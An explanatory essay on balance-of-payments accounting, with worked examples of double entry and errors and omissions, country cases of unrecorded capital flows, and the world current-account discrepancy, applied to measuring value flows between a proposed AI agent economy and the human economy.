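# Balance-of-payments accounting for value flows between AI agent economies and the human economy

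## What a balance of payments records, and why an agent economy might need one

A balance of payments is a record of all the transactions between the residents of one economy and the rest of the world over a period, usually a quarter or a year. Governments compile it to see what their country earns abroad, what it spends there and how it finances the difference. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, issued its first balance-of-payments manual in January 1948, according to the IMF's *Introduction* to the seventh edition. Compilers enter every transaction twice, so the totals should match. They usually do not, and the published tables show the gap on a separate line, traditionally called "errors and omissions".

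Such an account might also suit an economy that is not a country. AI agents are programs, most of them now built on language models, that can search, negotiate and pay on behalf of a person or a firm. If large numbers of them trade with one another in markets partly separate from ordinary ones, people outside will want to know how much value enters, how much leaves, and whether some of it leaves by unmonitored routes. Nobody appears to have published a balance of payments for an agent economy, so anyone who wants one has to borrow the method from national statistics and see how much of it still works.

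### The sandbox economy

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. The term comes from programming, where a sandbox is a closed space in which code can run without doing damage elsewhere. The paper classifies these economies by origin and permeability. Somebody may build an agent economy on purpose, say to test agents safely, or it may emerge because many people and firms adopt agents at about the same time. Permeability is how open the boundary with the human economy is. The two vary independently. A planned agent economy can be wide open, and an unplanned one may turn out fairly closed because humans and agents find it awkward to do business with each other. Unless something changes, Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast, highly permeable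 agent economy that nobody designed.

At the far end of that path, they note, the sandbox amounts to AI agents taking part in the existing economy. An external account would still have something to describe, because it requires a rule for who belongs to which economy but no barrier between them. France and Germany share a currency and a customs union, but each still compiles a balance of payments because a rule settles who belongs to which country.

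Tomašev and colleagues argue for partly insulating the human economy from the agent economy, partly because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. Human supervision in real time will often be impossible, so any limits must be in place beforehand. Their precedent is high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. Many researchers think that feedback among such algorithms produced the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden and severe fall in the stock market. A similar collapse in an open agent economy could spill over into the human one. The argument relies heavily on this analogy, and Tomašev and colleagues grant that trading algorithms are far simpler than the agents they have in mind, so it is hard to know whether the precedent overstates or understates the danger.

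Tomašev and colleagues propose, among other things, a separate currency for agents, which would help insulate everyone else's money from the agents' rapid dealings. The insulation would be partial, because agents have to trade with people and ordinary businesses, and a fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless". Users might therefore swap ordinary money for agent currency to secure a budget of computing time, or swap agent currency back to pay for something in the physical world. Regulators would have to make sure that these exchanges did not undo the insulation, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that this may take some human oversight. Whoever did this would need at least a count of what passed through the exchange in each direction, which is already part of a balance of payments.

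An external account captures only part of permeability, though. Tomašev and colleagues define permeability as the extent to which developments inside the sandbox can affect the outside, and the reverse. A ledger records transactions, which in practice mostly means payments, and influence can occur without any payment crossing the boundary. In one of their scenarios, two people want the same holiday accommodation for the same date, and each has an assistant agent bidding for it through a third agent that handles the booking. One assistant gives way, the other compensates it in agent currency, and the first keeps the money for a later request that its user cares about more. The compensation never leaves the agent economy, so no external account would include it, yet it changed where someone went on holiday. Conversely, a firm that loads its agents' wallets each Monday and withdraws the unspent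 money each Friday would generate large flows in both directions with hardly any influence on anyone.

The totals also would not show who gained. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which the more capable of two negotiating assistants won better terms for its user. Two people could put equal sums into an agent economy and take out very unequal ones, and the economy's total inflows and outflows would be the same as if they had taken out equal sums.

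A balance of payments would measure only one channel of permeability as Tomašev and colleagues define it, the exchange of value. Their definition gives no unit for any channel. They also say that insulation depends on the share of all economic activity that runs through the sandbox. Economists compute something comparable for countries when they divide trade by national output, and an external account would provide the numerator for the sandbox.

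### Residence and double entry

To decide which transactions cross a border, balance-of-payments compilers assign each transactor to one economy by residence. Residence depends on the transactor's centre of economic interest, not its nationality. A Swedish tourist eating dinner in Rome is still a resident of Sweden, so the meal is an Italian export even though it never leaves Italy. The Italian subsidiary of a Swedish firm is a resident of Italy, so what it buys from its parent is an Italian import.

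The IMF's *Release of New Standards for Macroeconomic Statistics (BPM7)* (2025) describes the principle as one of residence and economic presence, "not necessarily physical presence", and gives the ownership of intellectual property as an example. It also notes that multinational firms, which spread production over many countries, make this rule hard to apply. The IMF keeps residence as the basis but adds supplementary tables, such as one that separates domestically controlled firms from foreign-controlled ones. AI agents seem to pose a harder version of the same problem, since an agent may run on a server in one country for a principal (the person or organisation it acts for) in another. The worked ledger for an agent economy has to settle how to draw a boundary around agents.

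Once residence is settled, the bookkeeping is double entry. Each transaction gives rise to two entries of equal size, a credit and a debit. Credits cover exports, income receivable, reductions in assets and increases in liabilities. Debits cover imports, income payable, increases in assets and reductions in liabilities. The IMF's *Overview of the Integrated Framework*, a draft chapter of the seventh edition, illustrates the rule with small cases, each from the point of view of the resident:

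- A resident sells goods worth 100 to a foreigner for currency. Exports get a credit of 100. Currency, an asset that has increased, gets a debit of 100.
- A resident borrows 70 in cash from abroad. The new liability is a credit and the cash a debit.
- A country sends goods worth 100 as humanitarian aid. Exports get a credit of 100, and since nothing comes back, compilers enter a transfer of 100 as the debit.

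The aid case shows that "payments" is a slightly misleading word. Nobody paid for the goods, but they are still recorded at their value, with an offsetting entry added to balance the accounts. If an agent gave a useful service to someone outside its economy for free, a strict compiler of the accounts would have to record it the same way.

### The three accounts

The entries fall into three accounts. The current account covers trade in goods and services, income and transfers. Income here means what one party owes another for the use of its labour, money or natural resources: wages, interest, dividends, rent. Transfers are one-way payments, such as the money that migrants send home or a government's contribution to aid. The IMF's *Selected Issues in Integrated Balance of Payments and International Investment Position Analysis* writes the balance as

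current balance = exports − imports + net earned income + net transfer income.

The capital account is usually much smaller. It records capital transfers, which are one-way payments for capital purposes, and sales and purchases of assets that are neither produced nor financial claims, such as licences or land sold to a foreign embassy. BPM7 also puts Bitcoin here, which matters for agents that pay in crypto-assets.

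The financial account covers dealings in financial assets and liabilities, such as shares, bonds, loans, bank deposits and the central bank's reserves. Its balance is the value of the foreign assets that residents acquired minus the value of the liabilities to foreigners that they took on. Compilers record the current and capital accounts gross, showing credits and debits separately, but they record the financial account net, so purchases and sales of the same kind of asset cancel. An agent that buys and resells the same token with outsiders a thousand times in a day therefore adds almost nothing to the financial account.

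A country that spends more abroad than it earns there must borrow or sell assets to cover the difference, so the sum of the current and capital balances should equal the financial balance. Statisticians call this figure net lending when it is positive and net borrowing when it is negative. The draft chapter's model country has a current balance of 13 and a capital balance of −3, which add up to 10. Its residents acquired foreign assets worth 57 and took on liabilities worth 47, so its financial balance is also 10.

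These are flows over a period. The corresponding stock, the international investment position, lists what residents own and owe abroad on a given date. In the same example, the country's net foreign assets rise from 469 to 487 over the period. Transactions account for 10 of the increase. The other 8 comes from movements in prices and exchange rates, which changed the value of existing holdings. The IMF made reconciling flows and stocks central to its new manual and changed the manual's title to reflect this.

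Recording stocks as well as flows answers part of the objection about influence. If people hold a currency made for agents and a crash among the agents halves its price overnight, the balance of payments does not record the loss, because no transaction has crossed the boundary. The investment position does show that people outside the agent economy are poorer. Such losses are one way the contagion that worries Tomašev and colleagues would reach the human economy, and an account of flows alone would omit them.

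### A worked example, with a residual

Suppose a country exports 500 and imports 540. Its residents receive 10 more in investment and labour income from abroad than they pay out, and send 5 more in transfers abroad than they receive. The current balance is 500 − 540 + 10 − 5 = −35. Since the capital balance is 0, the country appears to have borrowed a net 35 from the rest of the world.

The figures for the financial account come from other sources, chiefly banks and investors, where the trade figures come largely from customs. Suppose those sources report that residents acquired foreign assets worth 20 and took on foreign liabilities worth 70. The financial balance is 20 − 70 = −50. The country now appears to have borrowed 50. Errors and omissions are the financial balance minus the sum of the current and capital balances:

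errors and omissions = −50 − (−35 + 0) = −15.

According to the IMF, a negative residual such as −15 may mean that credits in the current and capital accounts are too high, debits in those accounts are too low, the recorded acquisition of foreign assets is too low, or the recorded liabilities are too high. The table works out two of these cases.

| | As recorded | If residents also bought foreign assets worth 15 | If exports were really 485 |
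|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | 500 | 500 | 485 |
| Imports | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Net investment and labour income | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Net transfers | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Current balance | −35 | −35 | −50 |
| Capital balance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign assets acquired | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| Liabilities incurred | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Financial balance | −50 | −35 | −50 |
| Errors and omissions | −15 | 0 | 0 |

An unrecorded purchase of foreign assets might occur when a resident borrows 15 from a foreign lender and uses it to buy shares abroad through an undeclared account. The statisticians record the loan as a liability of the country but miss the shares. Overstated exports usually result from a wrong invoice or a shipment that customs counted twice, though a firm may also inflate its sales on purpose. Correcting either error would bring the residual to zero, but the corrected accounts would describe different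 situations. If the share purchase was missing, residents spent 35 more abroad than they earned there, and some of them were quietly moving wealth out. If exports were overstated, the country overspent by 50 and nobody was hiding wealth abroad. The residual alone can't distinguish between these cases, because in both the errors add up to −15.

That sum may hide larger errors that offset each other. Missing asset purchases of 40 would push the residual down to −40, and unrecorded exports of 25, if the banks had captured the payment for them, would bring it back up to −15. For this reason the IMF calls the residual an incomplete measure and advises compilers to study its pattern over time. A residual that keeps the same sign for years suggests a bias in one or more components, whereas one that fluctuates suggests that the two sides of transactions are being recorded in different periods. The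 IMF does not set an acceptable size and recommends comparing the residual with national output or gross flows. It also warns against treating the residual as a record of compilers' mistakes, since incomplete sources and poor reporting are far more often the cause.

### Sign and name

Two conventions differ between older and newer tables. Up to the fifth edition of the manual, compilers gave the financial account a positive balance when money came in. The sixth edition, published in 2009, replaced credits and debits in that account with net acquisition of assets and net incurrence of liabilities, which, as the IMF notes, reversed the sign of its balance. The older tables would show a financial balance of +50 for the country above. They also calculated errors and omissions differently, as the amount needed to bring the sum of the three balances to zero. Here the balances sum to −35 + 0 + 50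 = 15, so errors and omissions are −15, the same figure as before.

The name changed in the seventh edition of the IMF's manual (BPM7), released on 20 March 2025 before language editing was finished. A draft annex, *Changes from BPM6*, replaces "net errors and omissions" with "statistical discrepancy", which means the same thing. The draft chapter on the accounting framework uses the new term and keeps the sign, so if the current and capital accounts have a combined balance of 29 and the financial account has a balance of 31, the discrepancy is +2. The IMF asks countries to adopt the manual by 2029–2030, so the old name is likely to stay in many national tables for some years, and economists will no doubt go on using it.

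### What leaves no trace in the residual

In the example of the undeclared shares, statisticians recorded the loan but missed the other entry. Missing one entry always changes the residual, errors and omissions, but missing both can leave it unchanged. Suppose a firm sells goods worth 100 abroad without telling customs and keeps the proceeds in an undeclared foreign account. Recorded exports and recorded foreign assets are then both too low by 100. The current balance and the financial balance are wrong by the same amount, so the residual is the same as if the firm had declared everything, and studying it cannot reveal this two-sided omission.

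The distinction between missing one entry and missing both is likely to matter a great deal for an agent economy. Suppose a person pays an agent through a gateway, a controlled point where value passes between the agent economy and the human one. The gateway's operator logs the payment, but if nobody logs the work the agent did in return, the record is one-sided and the residual, errors and omissions, changes. Agents and people may also trade in kind. In another scenario in *Virtual Agent Economies*, about robots that coordinate their errands, agents hand over their sensor data to an online agent that sells such information. If a person or an ordinary firm bartered data for an agent's services in the same way, no payment would pass through a gateway, quite possibly neither entry would be recorded, and errors and omissions would not change.

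For the residual to be informative, the entries must also come from sources whose figures can differ, such as customs and banks. If a compiler had only a payment log and entered each payment once as money and once as an assumed purchase of the same value, the residual would always be zero, however much value had left by other routes.

Statisticians usually fill in missing entries from the other party's records, which they call mirror statistics. The IMF asks both parties to a transaction to report it consistently, partly so that each can check its data against the other's. Italy's recorded exports to Germany, for example, should match Germany's recorded imports from Italy. An agent economy's only partner would be the whole human economy, so its mirror statistics would have to come from the banks, card companies and ordinary businesses that deal with agents, which would need to distinguish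 agents' payments from other payments.

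## What errors and omissions revealed in Italy, Sweden, Turkey and Slovakia

The experience of Italy, Sweden, Turkey and Slovakia only partly supports treating accumulated errors and omissions as wealth that residents secretly sent abroad, and supports it more in some of these countries than in others. Economists have often read the running total that way, while the IMF takes errors and omissions of the same sign year after year as a hint of bias in the records. If a gateway's payment log and the record of services in an agent economy disagreed in the same direction month after month, anyone compiling the accounts would be tempted to call the difference leakage.

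### Italy: exports without receipts

Italy's errors and omissions became very large at the start of the 1990s, as the country finished lifting its foreign exchange controls. *Errors and omissions in the balance of payments* (Committeri, 1999), a Bank of Italy working paper, attributes most of the gap to exporters who were paid into accounts outside Italy and did not report the money, while the trade statistics still counted the goods.

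Suppose an Italian manufacturer ships machines worth 100 to a German buyer and declares the shipment, so the trade figures show a credit of 100. The buyer pays into the manufacturer's account in Zurich. The manufacturer now owns a foreign asset worth 100, which should be recorded as a debit, but no Italian bank handled the money and only the manufacturer could report it. If it does not, errors and omissions are 0 − 100 = −100. The gap appears only because the manufacturer declared the goods truthfully. If the buyer had paid into an account in Milan, the Milan bank would have acquired a claim of 100 on a foreign bank, and its report would have supplied the debit.

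On this reading, *Errors and omissions in the balance of payments* puts the net outflow missing from the official figures at about 1 per cent of GDP a year, on average, from 1990 to 1997. By the end of 1997 these outflows had built up foreign assets worth 7.3 per cent of GDP. When Committeri includes them, Italy becomes a net creditor from 1995 onwards, by 6.5 per cent of GDP at the end of 1997. The difference between the two figures implies that Italy would have been a slight net debtor without the hidden assets, so whether it was a debtor or a creditor depended on how one interpreted the residual.

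Committeri makes the estimate conditional on his thesis being true. The residual would also be −100 if the manufacturer had only claimed to ship the goods. The timing supports his account, since a firm can more easily keep money in Zurich once exchange controls have gone. But he also notes that financial globalisation made the data more expensive to collect and weakened their coverage. Secret accounts and worse statistics would therefore have appeared at about the same time, so the timing alone can't distinguish between them.

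The residual also doesn't show where the money went next. Suppose the manufacturer's Zurich bank uses the 100 to buy Italian government bonds from an Italian seller. Italy's statisticians see a foreign buyer and record a new liability of 100, along with the 100 that the seller received from abroad, though the bonds in fact belong to an Italian. Errors and omissions are still −100, but now recorded liabilities are too high, whereas before recorded assets were too low. Committeri could not tell how the outflow divided between the two cases, but concluded that in either case Italy's financial openness, its foreign assets and liabilities relative to the size of its economy, would look much the same as before.

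The later history is hard to explain with a simple story about exporters. *Net Errors and Omissions* (Kilibarda, 2013), by the official in charge of Montenegro's balance of payments, lists the residual as a percentage of GDP for a number of European countries. The table below adds up his annual figures for Italy and for Sweden, which is discussed next.

| Sum of annual errors and omissions, % of GDP | Italy | Sweden |
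|---|---|---|
| 1995–1998 | −6.9 | −5.3 |
| 1999–2003 | −0.1 | −8.6 |
| 2004–2006 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| 2007–2009 | +1.2 | −26.2 |
| 2010–2011 | −3.6 | +2.6 |

Italy's residual was −2.1 per cent of GDP in 1998 and −0.1 per cent in 1999. The series is consistent with either exporters starting to report their foreign accounts or compilers changing how they collected the data. According to NationStat's *Italy Net errors and omissions*, which relays World Bank data, the residual later reached a low of −36.7 billion dollars in 2010 and a high of +35.7 billion in 2014. A steady habit of hiding export receipts doesn't produce such a swing, so Committeri's reading is plausible for the years he studied but can't be extended to later years.

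### Sweden: wealth that left after 1989

Sweden lifted its capital controls in 1989 and kept taxes on wealth and inheritance that were high by international standards. Errors and omissions, which had been close to zero, then turned negative and stayed negative until 2003, except in 1991 and 1993.

The missing entry here need not involve trade. For example, a household sends 100 from its Swedish bank to an account in Luxembourg and buys shares there. The Swedish bank reports that its foreign funds have fallen by 100, which is a credit. Only the household could report the matching debit for the shares. In 2003 Blomberg, Forss and Karlsson, economists at the Swedish central bank, pointed out that individuals' investments abroad tend to escape the statistics even where the rules require people to report them. *The determinants of errors and omissions in a small and open economy*, by Širaňová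 and Tiruneh, cites them in support of the same point about Slovakia.

Two economists who reconstructed the distribution of Swedish wealth from 1873 to 2006 turned this residual into an estimate of what rich households owned abroad. They suspected that official figures, which show the richest 1 per cent with 18.5 per cent of household wealth in 2006, left out what had gone to foreign banks. Their procedure was short:

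- Take errors and omissions for each year since 1975 and discard 35 per cent as accounting and valuation errors.
- Add up the remainder over the years, once with no return on the money and once with a return of 5 per cent a year.
- Assign all of it to the richest 1 per cent of households, some 40,000 to 50,000 of them, and add it to the country's total wealth as well.

By 2006, Sweden's hidden wealth came to 261 billion kronor if it earned no return and 432 billion if it did, in 2006 prices. Counting this wealth raises the richest 1 per cent's share of wealth from 18.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent in the first case and 24.7 per cent in the second.

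A second residual is the gap between what Swedish households saved according to the national accounts and what they saved according to records of deposits, shares and other financial assets. It gives 378 billion kronor assuming no return on the hidden wealth and 735 billion assuming one. The four estimates of this wealth run from 261 to 735 billion, so the highest is nearly three times the lowest. The second residual began to show outflows in the early 1980s, before Sweden lifted the controls, so it may include wealth that never left the country.

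The percentages in the procedure are rough. Blomberg and her colleagues had traced about 14 per cent of the residual to known valuation errors in the export statistics and thought that other errors were at least as large. The two economists settled on 35 per cent after talking to the people who compile the figures, and they chose the richest 1 per cent in the same way. They acknowledged this and said they wanted only an order of magnitude. In a similar exercise for the United States, adding the accumulated discrepancy and the fortunes of the very rich raised the top share in 2004 only from 33.4 to 34.6 per cent. This supports their reading of Sweden, where the tax motive was unusually strong, but the comparison covers only two countries.

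Just after their data ended, errors and omissions were −7.3 per cent of GDP in 2007, −13.5 per cent in 2008 and −5.4 per cent in 2009, according to Kilibarda's table. The Swedish procedure treats 65 per cent of errors and omissions as wealth hidden by the richest households. That would mean they hid about 17 per cent of a year's GDP in three years, most of it during a banking crisis. It is hard to believe that all of this was tax evasion. Either the share of innocent error had grown far beyond 35 per cent, or something other than households was affecting the figure. If a fixed share is unreasonable for 2008, the case for using one for 1998 is weaker too.

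Later researchers found better evidence of hidden Scandinavian wealth without using the residual. In 2015 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published results from files leaked from HSBC's Swiss branch. With help from Scandinavian governments and journalists, *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017) matched the files to individual tax records in Norway, Sweden and Denmark. The leak did not come from a tax authority's campaign against the bank, so investigators had not singled out its clients. The bank also recorded the money's ultimate owners. The match can show who had hidden wealth, which the Swedish economists had to assume. It confirms that such wealth existed, but not that their total was right.

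Errors and omissions would also have missed some of the wealth moved abroad. The residual was near zero before 1989 even though the Swedish central bank had approved some very large private transfers abroad. Officials recorded these transfers, so they left no gap in the accounts. The residual can be zero even when residents hold a great deal of wealth abroad, as long as statisticians know about it.

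### Turkey: a sign that keeps changing

In October 2008 Turkey recorded errors and omissions of +7.6 billion dollars, the largest monthly figure in at least ten years, and the central bank investigated. The lira had lost a quarter of its value in the first 22 days of the month and then recovered part of the loss. A spokesman told Bloomberg that residents selling foreign currency helped explain the figure (Hürriyet Daily News, *Turks sell foreign currency*). Foreign-currency deposits at banks had fallen by about 13.6 billion dollars as customers changed dollars into lira.

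The deposits alone can't be the explanation. A Turk who changes a dollar deposit into lira at a Turkish bank is dealing with another resident, so nothing enters the balance of payments. Errors and omissions change if the dollars come from a source the compilers had not counted, such as cash kept at home. When a saver brings in 100 dollars in notes, the bank reports an increase in its foreign assets, a debit of 100. The saver has given up a foreign asset of 100, which calls for a credit, but the compilers didn't know the saver owned it, so errors and omissions are +100. An economist looking only at the total might conclude that 100 dollars had secretly entered the country, when the notes were already there.

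The saver's notes were presumably a hidden outflow when someone first brought them home or put them aside, so a positive figure now may reverse a negative one from years earlier.

Over longer periods, Turkey's net errors and omissions switch between positive and negative. The OECD series in FRED's *Total Net Errors and Omissions of Balance of Payments for Turkey* was positive in 1984, negative from 1985 to 1987, positive in 1988 and 1989, and negative in 1990. Recent amounts are much larger. NationStat's *Turki Kesalahan dan omisi, bersih*, which uses World Bank data, gives −7.7 billion dollars for 2020, +9.7 billion for 2021, +28.8 billion for 2022, −11.3 billion for 2023 and −18.0 billion for 2024. The average for the ten years to 2024 is about +0.16 billion a year, less than a hundredth of the 2022 figure.

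A residual that sums to almost nothing over ten years does not support the idea that wealth was steadily leaving or entering Turkey unrecorded, but it does not show that all the money was accounted for. Širaňová and Tiruneh note that the illicit part of the residual may change direction, for example if higher taxes drive capital out and a later tax cut brings it home. Turkish savers who hoard dollars in one year and sell them in another would produce much the same figures as a bank that reports payments late. A monthly figure with a known cause, like that of October 2008, is more informative about Turkey than the sign of any year's total.

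### Slovakia: a persistent sign without hot money

The Slovak residual fluctuated around zero until 2008, then fell quarter after quarter into negative figures. Many economists would have suspected "hot money", short-term capital that crosses borders quickly in search of profit or safety. Širaňová and Tiruneh, of the Slovak Academy of Sciences, tested this in 2015 with quarterly data from the first quarter of 1997 to the second quarter of 2014.

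They first looked for a break in the series, using tests that do not require the researcher to know the date in advance, and found one in the middle of 2008. Before then they could treat the residual as a random series, with differences in the timing of records behind most of its movement. For the 24 quarters from the third quarter of 2008 they asked whether it moved together, over the long run, with any particular item in the accounts. They used the "bounds test", which suits small samples. In simplified form it estimates

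change in residual = constant + recent changes in the residual and in item X + a × (last quarter's residual) + b × (last quarter's X) + error,

and checks whether a and b are both zero. If they are, nothing ties the level of the residual to the level of X. If the test statistic is above the upper of two critical values, the two series have a stable relation.

The residual was most strongly linked to trade in services and to the earnings of Slovaks working abroad. For exports of services, the test statistic was 30.7, against an upper critical value of 9.3 at the strictest significance level. Goods trade and direct investment abroad also had a long-run relation with the residual, but portfolio investment and short-term lending, where hot money would most likely travel, did not. Measures of false invoicing for goods, built by comparing Slovakia's trade figures with those of its partners, showed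 no sign that it drove the residual.

Slovakia's residual kept the same sign for six years, but it did not behave like speculative capital leaving the country. Širaňová and Tiruneh suggest several other possible causes. Exporters may have shipped goods on credit to foreign customers who then went bankrupt, so the trade figures recorded sales that were never paid for. Exchange rates may have changed the value of payments between invoice and settlement. The residual may also reflect errors in estimated earnings. Slovakia's central bank uses a model to estimate what seasonal and cross-border workers earn, and the crisis cut both their numbers and their pay. If the model still assumed the old earnings, the current account included income that no one had received. Širaňová and Tiruneh lean towards this explanation over the alternative that workers kept unreported money abroad.

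Definitions also affect errors and omissions. When Slovakia's statisticians switched from counting every good that crossed the border to counting goods that changed hands between residents and non-residents, errors and omissions for 2010 and 2011 fell by more than half in absolute terms. The trade was the same, but the compilers had applied the residence rule more strictly. A compiler who drew the boundary of an agent economy in two different ways could expect similar shifts.

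Širaňová and Tiruneh's result does not rule out false invoicing by Slovak firms. False invoices could be hidden in services trade just as in goods trade, but they could not test for this because no database showed both countries' records of trade in services. They also thought that the link with direct investment might reflect tax planning by companies. The test also used little data. It compared more than twenty items, one at a time, with only 24 quarters of a falling series, so some items would appear related simply because they were also trending. Širaňová and Tiruneh name the variables left out of each equation as a serious problem. When they combined several items in one regression, exports of services usually kept their negative effect and imports of services lost theirs. This suggests that recorded exports were too high or that receipts never reached Slovakia, the same ambiguity as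 in Italy.

### Capital flight as a residual

Capital flight is money that leaves a country to escape risk, tax or political control. Because the owners do not report it, economists have estimated it as what remains after accounting for everything else. In 1986, Cuddington estimated it by adding errors and omissions to recorded short-term outflows. Širaňová and Tiruneh complain that he justified this step by little more than a "widespread belief" that errors and omissions are mostly unrecorded short-term capital, and that later authors took the link for granted.

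A second version starts from a country's sources of foreign money. Beja (2007), in *Forensic Accounting*, a study of the Philippines from 1990 to 2005, writes it as

flight = increase in foreign debt + other capital inflows − current-account deficit − additions to reserves − errors and omissions.

Suppose a country borrows 30 abroad and receives 10 in direct investment. It uses 15 to cover its current-account deficit and adds 5 to the central bank's reserves. The remaining 20 has no recorded use, and the method assumes that residents took it out of the country. If the official tables already show 8 of unexplained outflow as errors and omissions, Beja subtracts it, which leaves 12 as the estimate of capital flight. Cuddington instead counts the errors and omissions as capital flight, although both use the same entry in the tables.

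Beja first corrects the debt figures for exchange rate changes, since the dollar value of a yen loan increases when the yen rises, even if nobody borrows more. He then adds estimates of false invoicing and of the money that Filipinos abroad send home informally. Unrecorded transactions over the sixteen years total 192 billion dollars in 1995 prices, of which 81 billion is financial flight.

Beja's total adds inflows and outflows without regard to sign. For 1990 he finds 1.5 billion dollars of false invoicing, 0.7 billion of remittances, −1.1 billion of financial flight and −1.2 billion of "other counterpart adjustments", and he reports unrecorded transactions of 4.5 billion, the sum of their absolute values. This is a reasonable measure of how much the official tables missed, but not of how much the Philippines lost. The other counterpart adjustments, 45 billion dollars over the whole period,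 have no independent source. They are the amounts needed to make the adjusted accounts balance again, so nearly a quarter of the total for the period is itself a residual.

The main objection to this approach is that a residual is the net of all errors, many of them innocent. Kilibarda gives an example in which nobody hides anything. A Montenegrin firm imports goods worth 100 and pays a first instalment of 30. The accounts record the full import but the bank reports only 30, so errors and omissions are +70 until someone records the trade credit. In the same period a tourist pays 70 in cash for a room, and the owner spends the notes at a local grocer's. The tourism statistics include the 70, but no bank sees it, which adds −70. The published residual is therefore zero even though the accounts record both transactions incorrectly.

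The size of a country's errors and omissions is also a poor guide to its honesty. Kilibarda points out that Greece kept its own low, and that Spain's stayed between −0.6 and +0.2 per cent of GDP from 1993 to 2011. Sweden's were 13.5 per cent in one case, even though people there prefer cards to cash, which should make the statisticians' job easier. Iceland's went from −54.7 per cent of GDP in 2008 to +28.5 per cent in 2009. If the residual measured evasion, Icelanders would have hidden over half a year's output in 2008 and brought half of it back in 2009, which is implausible.

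### When a lasting sign counts as evidence

Persistence matters because timing errors cancel, while missing entries add up. If a gateway operator logs each payment a week late, every error over a year cancels except the last one. If instead agents sell 2 a week in services to outsiders and take the payment through a channel nobody logs, the cumulative gap is −104 after a year. Ordinary random errors of about 10 a week would typically add up to about 72 over the same year, since their total grows with the square root of the number of weeks, so the leak would barely stand out. After four years the gap would be −416 and the random part about 144, and a compiler could reasonably take notice. This is why Turkey's near-zero ten-year average is evidence against a steady leak, while its single-year figures are not evidence for one.

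A trend in the residual can reflect growth in the underlying flows or the use of unrevised data. In Slovakia the residual's swings grew over time, but mostly because trade and finance had grown. Relative to those flows the swings were fairly stable, so only the downward drift needed explaining. In 1996 Fausten and Brooks found a growing residual in Australia's accounts, and in 2003 Tombazos objected that the growth came from using early figures that statisticians had not yet revised. In 2004 Fausten and Pickett found that a positive bias remained in the Australian figures after several rounds of revision, which is better evidence than a first release.

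A sign that passes these checks means that something is systematically wrong, but the cause may be innocent. Reporting thresholds, for example, can bias accounts for years without anyone evading anything. Širaňová and Tiruneh report that banks did not record transfers below 12,500 euros between euro-area residents and outsiders, even though small sums such as migrants' remittances add up to a large amount. Agents that pay per request would make most of their payments far below any such threshold. If the rule exempted these payments but a separate survey picked up the services, the compiler's own methods would create a steady gap in one direction in the residual.

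Calling a lasting gap leakage requires a specific explanation of which entry is missing, who could have reported it and why they didn't, along with evidence from outside the residual. For Italy, Committeri had an explanation, in which exports appeared in customs records without a matching receipt and a change in the law had made this easier, but he couldn't see the accounts in Zurich. For Sweden, leaked bank files supplied something close to that evidence, but years later and for only one bank. Macroeconomic statistics can also supply some of it. *Who owns the wealth in tax havens?*, by Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, used newly published data to estimate how much household wealth each country holds in tax havens, about 10 per cent of world GDP in all.

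A gateway operator is in some ways better placed than a central bank, because it can check a suspected entry against the agent's log of the work.

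## The world current account and the comparison of two countries' records

A central bank has no log of every trader's work, but it can check its records against mirror statistics, which are other countries' records of the same flows. The world trades only with itself, so whatever one country earns abroad another must pay. All countries' current account balances should therefore add up to zero, but in practice they never do. Their sum shows how far countries' statistics disagree, even about flows that don't show up in any single country's errors and omissions.

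### The size and sign of the gap

Taylor's *World Payments Imbalances and U.S. Statistics* (1989) reports that countries' balances added up to a deficit of 10 to 20 billion dollars through most of the 1970s. By 1982 the deficit was almost six times its 1978 level. A deficit means that countries together recorded more payments than receipts, even though one country's payment is another's receipt. Motala's *Statistical Discrepancies in the World Current Account* (1997) puts the 1982 gap at 2 per cent of total credits and debits in the world's current accounts. The IMF's *External Sector Report* (2025) gives a surplus for recent years.

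| Year | Sum of all current balances, billion dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | −19.7 | Taylor |
| 1982 | −113.9 | Taylor |
| 1990 | −127.8 | Motala |
| 1995 | −82.4 | Motala |
| 2022 | +425 | IMF |
| 2023 | +312 | IMF |
| 2024 | +532 | IMF |

A later IMF paper, *Large Current Account Discrepancies are Persistent at the Global Level* (Gavrilovic, Gweder and colleagues, 2025), puts the world's 2024 current account surplus at almost 500 billion dollars.

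Nobody seems to have a good explanation for the change of sign. *The Great Confusion*, a newsletter from the research firm Exante Data, dates it to the mid-2000s and suggests that the sixth edition of the IMF's manual may have contributed. But the IMF published that edition in 2009, so it could account for the change only if countries had revised their earlier figures to fit the new rules.

The total also combines larger gaps that offset each other. Between 1990 and 1995 the world deficit shrank by a third, but the gap in goods trade, where recorded exports exceed recorded imports, grew from 16 to 115 billion dollars, and the gap in investment income, which has the opposite sign, grew from 110 to 166 billion. Gavrilovic and colleagues report that in 2024 goods and services raised the sum, while primary income (mostly interest, dividends and wages) again lowered it.

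### What the IMF's working party found

At the end of 1984 the IMF formed a working party to explain the deficit, with members from international bodies and several national statistical offices. Taylor, who had retired from the US Federal Reserve, served on its technical staff. The IMF's *Report on the World Current Account Discrepancy* (1987) presents the results. It does not cover goods trade, which was outside the working party's assignment. The other items summed to −84.9 billion dollars in 1983, and the group could account for 58.1 billion of that.

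The most important cause was income on foreign assets that the debtor's country recorded and the owner's country did not. For example, an American household earns 10 of interest on a deposit in a London bank and leaves it in the account. British statisticians, who receive the bank's report, enter 10 of income paid and 10 of new liabilities to a foreigner. American statisticians should enter 10 of income received and 10 of new foreign assets, but they enter neither because the household reports nothing. The missing American entries would have offset each other, so neither country's errors and omissions change, but the British record brings the world current account to −10.

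Such omissions had existed for years. Motala explains that they became noticeable when interest rates rose after 1979, because unrecorded assets then earned much more unrecorded income.

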